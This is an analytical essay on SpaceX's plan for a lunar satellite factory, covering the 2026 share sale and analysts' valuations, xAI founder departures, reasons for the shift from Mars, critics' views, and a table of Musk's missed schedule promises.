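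Debt and a wider sell-off in technology stocks explain the November fall better than anything about the Moon. SpaceX had just arranged $40 billion of financing to lease Nvidia chips, including $32 billion in bonds that sold only at high interest rates. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that lenders had tried to stop Musk from launching those chips into space. The chips secured the debt, and the lenders feared they could not recover and sell them if SpaceX defaulted. It is unclear whether the final agreement includes the restriction. Lenders would presumably object even more to sending chips to a lunar factory, so SpaceX might have to buy those chips without using them as security.

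The June valuations show what analysts thought investors were buying. Morningstar's figure for Starlink includes the launch business, and its dollar total was converted from the firm's value per share.

| Firm | Starlink | All AI | Orbital data centers alone | The Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | About $500 billion, with launch | $203 billion | Not separated | Zero |
| New Street Research | $650 billion | $1.55 trillion | $650 billion | Not listed |
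| PitchBook | $1.43 trillion | About $1 trillion | Not separated | Not listed |

*One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, a Morningstar analysis by Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), values SpaceX at $63 a share, less than half the offer price. Launch and Starlink account for $40 of that, AI for $16.50, and cash minus debt for about $6. The analysts did not model lunar operations, chip-making on the Moon or a city on Mars, and said this effectively valued them all at zero.

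Their most optimistic case, "Moonshot," does not involve the Moon. It assumes that SpaceX can reuse Starship quickly and that data centers in Earth orbit can compete with those on the ground. Even then, the orbital fleet supplies only 11.6 gigawatts in 2035, whereas Musk hopes to be adding 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029. Owens and colleagues give this case a 7 percent chance and value the shares at $154 if it happens.

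Their valuation is $72 below the offer price. Investors may have paid the extra $72 for a chance at profits from the Moon, Mars and chip-making. But an investor who gave the "Moonshot" case a 77 percent chance and a more modest orbital business 23 percent would arrive at $135 without counting the Moon. It is impossible to tell from the share price which kind of investor is typical.

New Street Research set a more optimistic target of $165 a share and attributed 28 percent of the company's value to orbital data centers, according to *SpaceX IPO valuation gets 330 bull case* (2026). PitchBook's estimate puts less weight on space. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026) treats roughly $1 trillion of the company's market value at the time as a premium for AI, and traces it mainly to contracts with Anthropic and Google for ground-based computing. Those contracts were worth about $26 billion a year, but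 either side could end them with 90 days' notice.

A lunar business would be hard to detect in the share price even if investors believed in it. If it were worth $1 trillion in 2050, its value today would be about $118 billion, or $9 a share, at the 9.3 percent annual cost of capital that Morningstar uses. If investors gave it a one-in-ten chance, it would add 90 cents a share. The shares fell by more than ten times that on November 20 alone. Only 4.2 percent of the company's shares could trade at first, which made large swings more likely.

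Later forecasts also varied mostly because analysts disagreed about AI and Starlink. In July the research firm MoffettNathanson set a price target of $131 for SpaceX shares. One of its objections, according to SatNews (2026), was that Musk's goal for 2029 would mean adding more computing capacity in a single year than that of all data centers now operating on Earth. The investment bank Raymond James set a target of $800, calling SpaceX's combination of businesses "the most significant infrastructure convergence since the advent of the Internet," according to The Daily Upside's *Bullishness Reigns in Wall Street’s SpaceX Coverage* (2026).

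Other critics worried about who would pay for the distant projects. City AM quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who feared that Starlink's profits "may be squandered on sending people to Mars." A lunar factory raises the same concern, because Musk holds about 82 percent of SpaceX's votes. Rainer Zitelmann, who wrote the article, instead wanted SpaceX to say more about how it could make money in space, including from real estate. He thought it was absurd to suppose that Musk would ignore a chance to profit.

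### The departures from xAI

Musk presented the lunar plan to xAI's staff on February 10, while the company was losing its founders. Tony Wu had announced his departure the day before, and Jimmy Ba announced his on the day of the meeting. Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin and Greg Yang had already left or stepped back, so only six of the twelve founders remained, including Musk.

Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter and that small teams using AI could now do remarkable things. Ba wrote that he wanted to rethink the big picture. Neither gave the Moon as a reason for leaving. Among those who had left earlier, Babuschkin started an investment firm and Yang cited Lyme disease.

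Musk suggested that some of the departures were not voluntary. He told the staff that some people are better suited to a company's early stages, and posted the next day that reorganizing xAI had "required parting ways with some people." SpacePolicyOnline reported that the reorganization took up most of the meeting and that Musk turned to the Moon only at the end.

The rest of Musk's xAI co-founders had reportedly left by the end of March. That month he wrote that xAI "was not built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it. Granda thinks xAI is losing the race to build the best AI models. That seems a likelier source of tension than the lunar factory, which has no start date. The departures matter to the lunar plan mainly because xAI is supposed to be a large customer for the satellites.

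### Why Musk turned from Mars

Musk's turn to the Moon surprised people who follow SpaceX closely. A year earlier, President Trump had promised in his inaugural address to send astronauts to Mars, and Musk had cheered. The Space Review called the change arguably the biggest surprise in space in the past year.

One explanation for the plan is pressure from NASA, which originally wanted SpaceX's lander to take astronauts to the Moon in 2024. As that date slipped, concern grew in Washington that China would get there first. In October 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, said he would let other companies compete for the first landing because SpaceX was behind. NASA then asked SpaceX and Blue Origin how they could speed up.

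SpaceX therefore had good reason to concentrate on its lander, but the NASA contract does not explain the satellite factory. The original contract was also worth only $2.9 billion, and SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly seven times that amount.

Another possible explanation is the share sale. In 2018 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told CNBC, "We can't go public until we're flying regularly to Mars." By December 2025 the company was preparing to sell shares, though it had sent nothing to Mars. The Space Review reported that Andrew Chanin, who runs a fund of space companies, and others suspected that SpaceX wanted the money mainly for orbital data centers. The Moon suited that purpose because it let Musk describe AI growth far beyond what rockets from Earth could support.

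The lunar plan may have helped the sale, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation for it. SpaceX made surprisingly little use of the plan in its pitch, leaving lunar industry out of its $28.5 trillion market estimate, where it could have added an impressive number. Musk also kept promoting the factory in August, after the sale was over.

Musk's own reason was that SpaceX could learn faster on the Moon. That had always been true, but Starship had fallen behind his schedule for Mars. He had talked of sending five uncrewed Starships there in 2026 and people in 2028. By February 2026 the rocket had neither reached orbit nor refueled in space, so SpaceX had little hope of using the Mars launch window at the end of the year. The next window was more than two years later, and SpaceX could practice landings on the Moon in the meantime.

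Demand for AI probably best explains the factory, while NASA's pressure and Starship's delays best explain the timing. In February, The Space Review raised the possibility that SpaceX might return to its old focus on Mars within a year. SpaceX had not done so by early December.

### Mars advocates, rivals and engineers

Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society and a prominent advocate of settling Mars, called the change "a huge mistake." He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city and that Musk had ignored problems with propulsion. Zubrin suspected that the potential wealth from AI had attracted Musk. He warned that if data centers in space could not compete with those on the ground, the losses could bring down all of Musk's companies.

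Zubrin's objection to the city is well founded. People need carbon and nitrogen for food and air, and lunar soil contains very little of either, whereas Mars has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide with some nitrogen. The objection applies less to a factory run mostly by robots, which would not have to grow food. Musk had written in the post announcing the change that SpaceX's mission remained the same, and he later suggested that going to the Moon first could lead to a Mars city sooner.

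Jeff Bezos, who owns Blue Origin, answered Musk's February announcement by posting a picture of a tortoise, an animal on the company's coat of arms. Many readers took it as a reference to the fable of the tortoise and the hare. Bezos likes the idea of orbital data centers but expects slower progress than Musk does. In October 2025 he said that they would beat ground data centers on cost "in the next couple of decades," whereas Musk's February estimate was two to three years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought orbital data centers might seem normal in about a decade.

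Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was harsher, and in February 2026 called the idea of putting data centers in space "ridiculous" under current conditions. Yet a few months earlier, as The Space Review noted, The Wall Street Journal had reported that he explored investing in the rocket company Stoke Space as part of his interest in orbital data centers. Bezos, Pichai and Altman were all talking about Earth orbit, but their doubts about Musk's schedule also apply to the Moon, because the lunar factory would come after the data centers in Earth orbit.

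Engineers and industry specialists disagree about whether computers belong in space. Marc Berte, founder of Overview Energy, argues that AI processors need frequent replacement, so it makes more sense to keep them on the ground and beam power down to them. His company plans to sell that power, but the objection is a good one, and replacing processors would be even harder far from Earth. Will Marshall, head of the satellite company Planet, calls orbital data centers "a very viable project long term." He also has a stake, because Planet is working with Google on a test.

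Pierre Lionnet, a space economist at the trade group Eurospace, is more concerned about the rocket. In Scientific American's *SpaceX’s historic IPO ignites the new space race*, he said that SpaceX depends on "one single point of failure, which is Starship." He said this in June, before the rocket reached orbit, but the lunar plan still depends entirely on it. Chad Anderson of the investment firm Space Capital, which owns SpaceX shares, replied in effect that the share sale would give engineers enough money to keep testing until Starship works.

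Specialists on lunar construction have been more open to the idea than much of the general press. Patrick Suermann thought a factory was reasonable, and Casey Handmer explained how someone might build the launcher. Jalopnik mocked Musk's lunar city but thought SpaceX's existing business looked solid. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026) did not mention the Moon in its headline.

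### How much Musk's missed dates matter

Musk's dates are unreliable, and this is the most common objection to the plan, but SpaceX has eventually done many of the things he promised. The Falcon Heavy and Starlink figures below come from Granda. The Starlink goal was an internal target.

| Promise | When made | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly Falcon Heavy, a large partly reusable rocket | 2011 | 2013 | Flew in 2018, five years late |
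| Earn $12 billion a year from Starlink | 2015 | 2022 | Earned $11.4 billion in 2025 |
| Fly a recovered Falcon 9 booster again | April 2016 | June 2016 | Flew in March 2017, nine months late |
| Send two passengers around the Moon | 2017 | Late 2018 | Never flew |
| Send people to Mars | 2017 | 2024 | Has not happened |
| Put Starship in orbit | September 2019 | March 2020 | Reached orbit in September 2026, six and a half years late |

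Granda scored 51 SpaceX commitments. Of the 41 with a clear outcome, the company met 66 percent, including a few only in part, but just 17 percent on time. The late ones took an average of 2.2 years longer than promised. SpaceX did best with rockets and crewed capsules, delivering all those with a known outcome. It had met none of its seven Mars targets, although four were still pending.

SpaceX has become more punctual at work it does repeatedly. It made 96 Falcon flights in 2023, when it aimed for more than 100, and 165 in 2025, when it planned 175 to 180. Starship development, where engineers are still working out the design, had a success rate of only 20 percent.

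Granda suggests adding about two years to any SpaceX date, with a wider margin for the Moon and Mars. Two years is probably too little for a lunar factory, because the average delay behind that figure leaves out promises that SpaceX hasn't kept, however overdue. Starship's flight to orbit, which Musk had expected within six months, was more than six years late.

Results since June show how rough the rule is. Granda expected Starship to start carrying commercial payloads in 2027 or 2028, but it released working Starlink satellites in September 2026, within SpaceX's own target. Granda also expected SpaceX to transfer propellant between two Starships on one of flights 13 to 15, but all three have flown without a transfer.

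SpaceX's record is good evidence that it will keep working on Starship and probably land one on the Moon, though years later than it first planned. John Logsdon, a historian of space policy at George Washington University, told Scientific American that Musk has "eventually done most of what he said he was going to do." That is a fair reason not to dismiss the plan just because Musk is often late.

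But SpaceX's record is much weaker evidence about whether it can refine metal on the Moon or make satellites from it. Its successes are mostly rockets, capsules and satellites, which engineers could build and repair on Earth. A lunar factory would need mining, metallurgy and robots that can keep one another running, and SpaceX has done none of this on the Moon. Musk has also not given a date for the factory, so the two-year adjustment cannot be applied to it.

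A record of delivering hardware doesn't show that a project will make money, and SpaceX has underestimated costs before. In 2019 it expected Starship's development to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, but by 2026 it had spent more than $15 billion. With a similar overrun, a $1 trillion lunar factory would cost at least $5 trillion.

Musk largely does not dispute the criticism of his dates. He has called his schedules "aspirational" and often jokes that SpaceX specializes in turning the impossible into the merely late. He has said less about the technical questions critics have raised, such as how the factory would get its first tens of megawatts of power or how much of each satellite it would import from Earth.

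Granda lists March 2027 as SpaceX's target for landing an uncrewed Starship on the Moon, but expects the landing in 2028 or 2029. SpaceX first has to show that it can refuel the ship in orbit. That test is likely to slip into 2027, so a landing by March looks unachievable.
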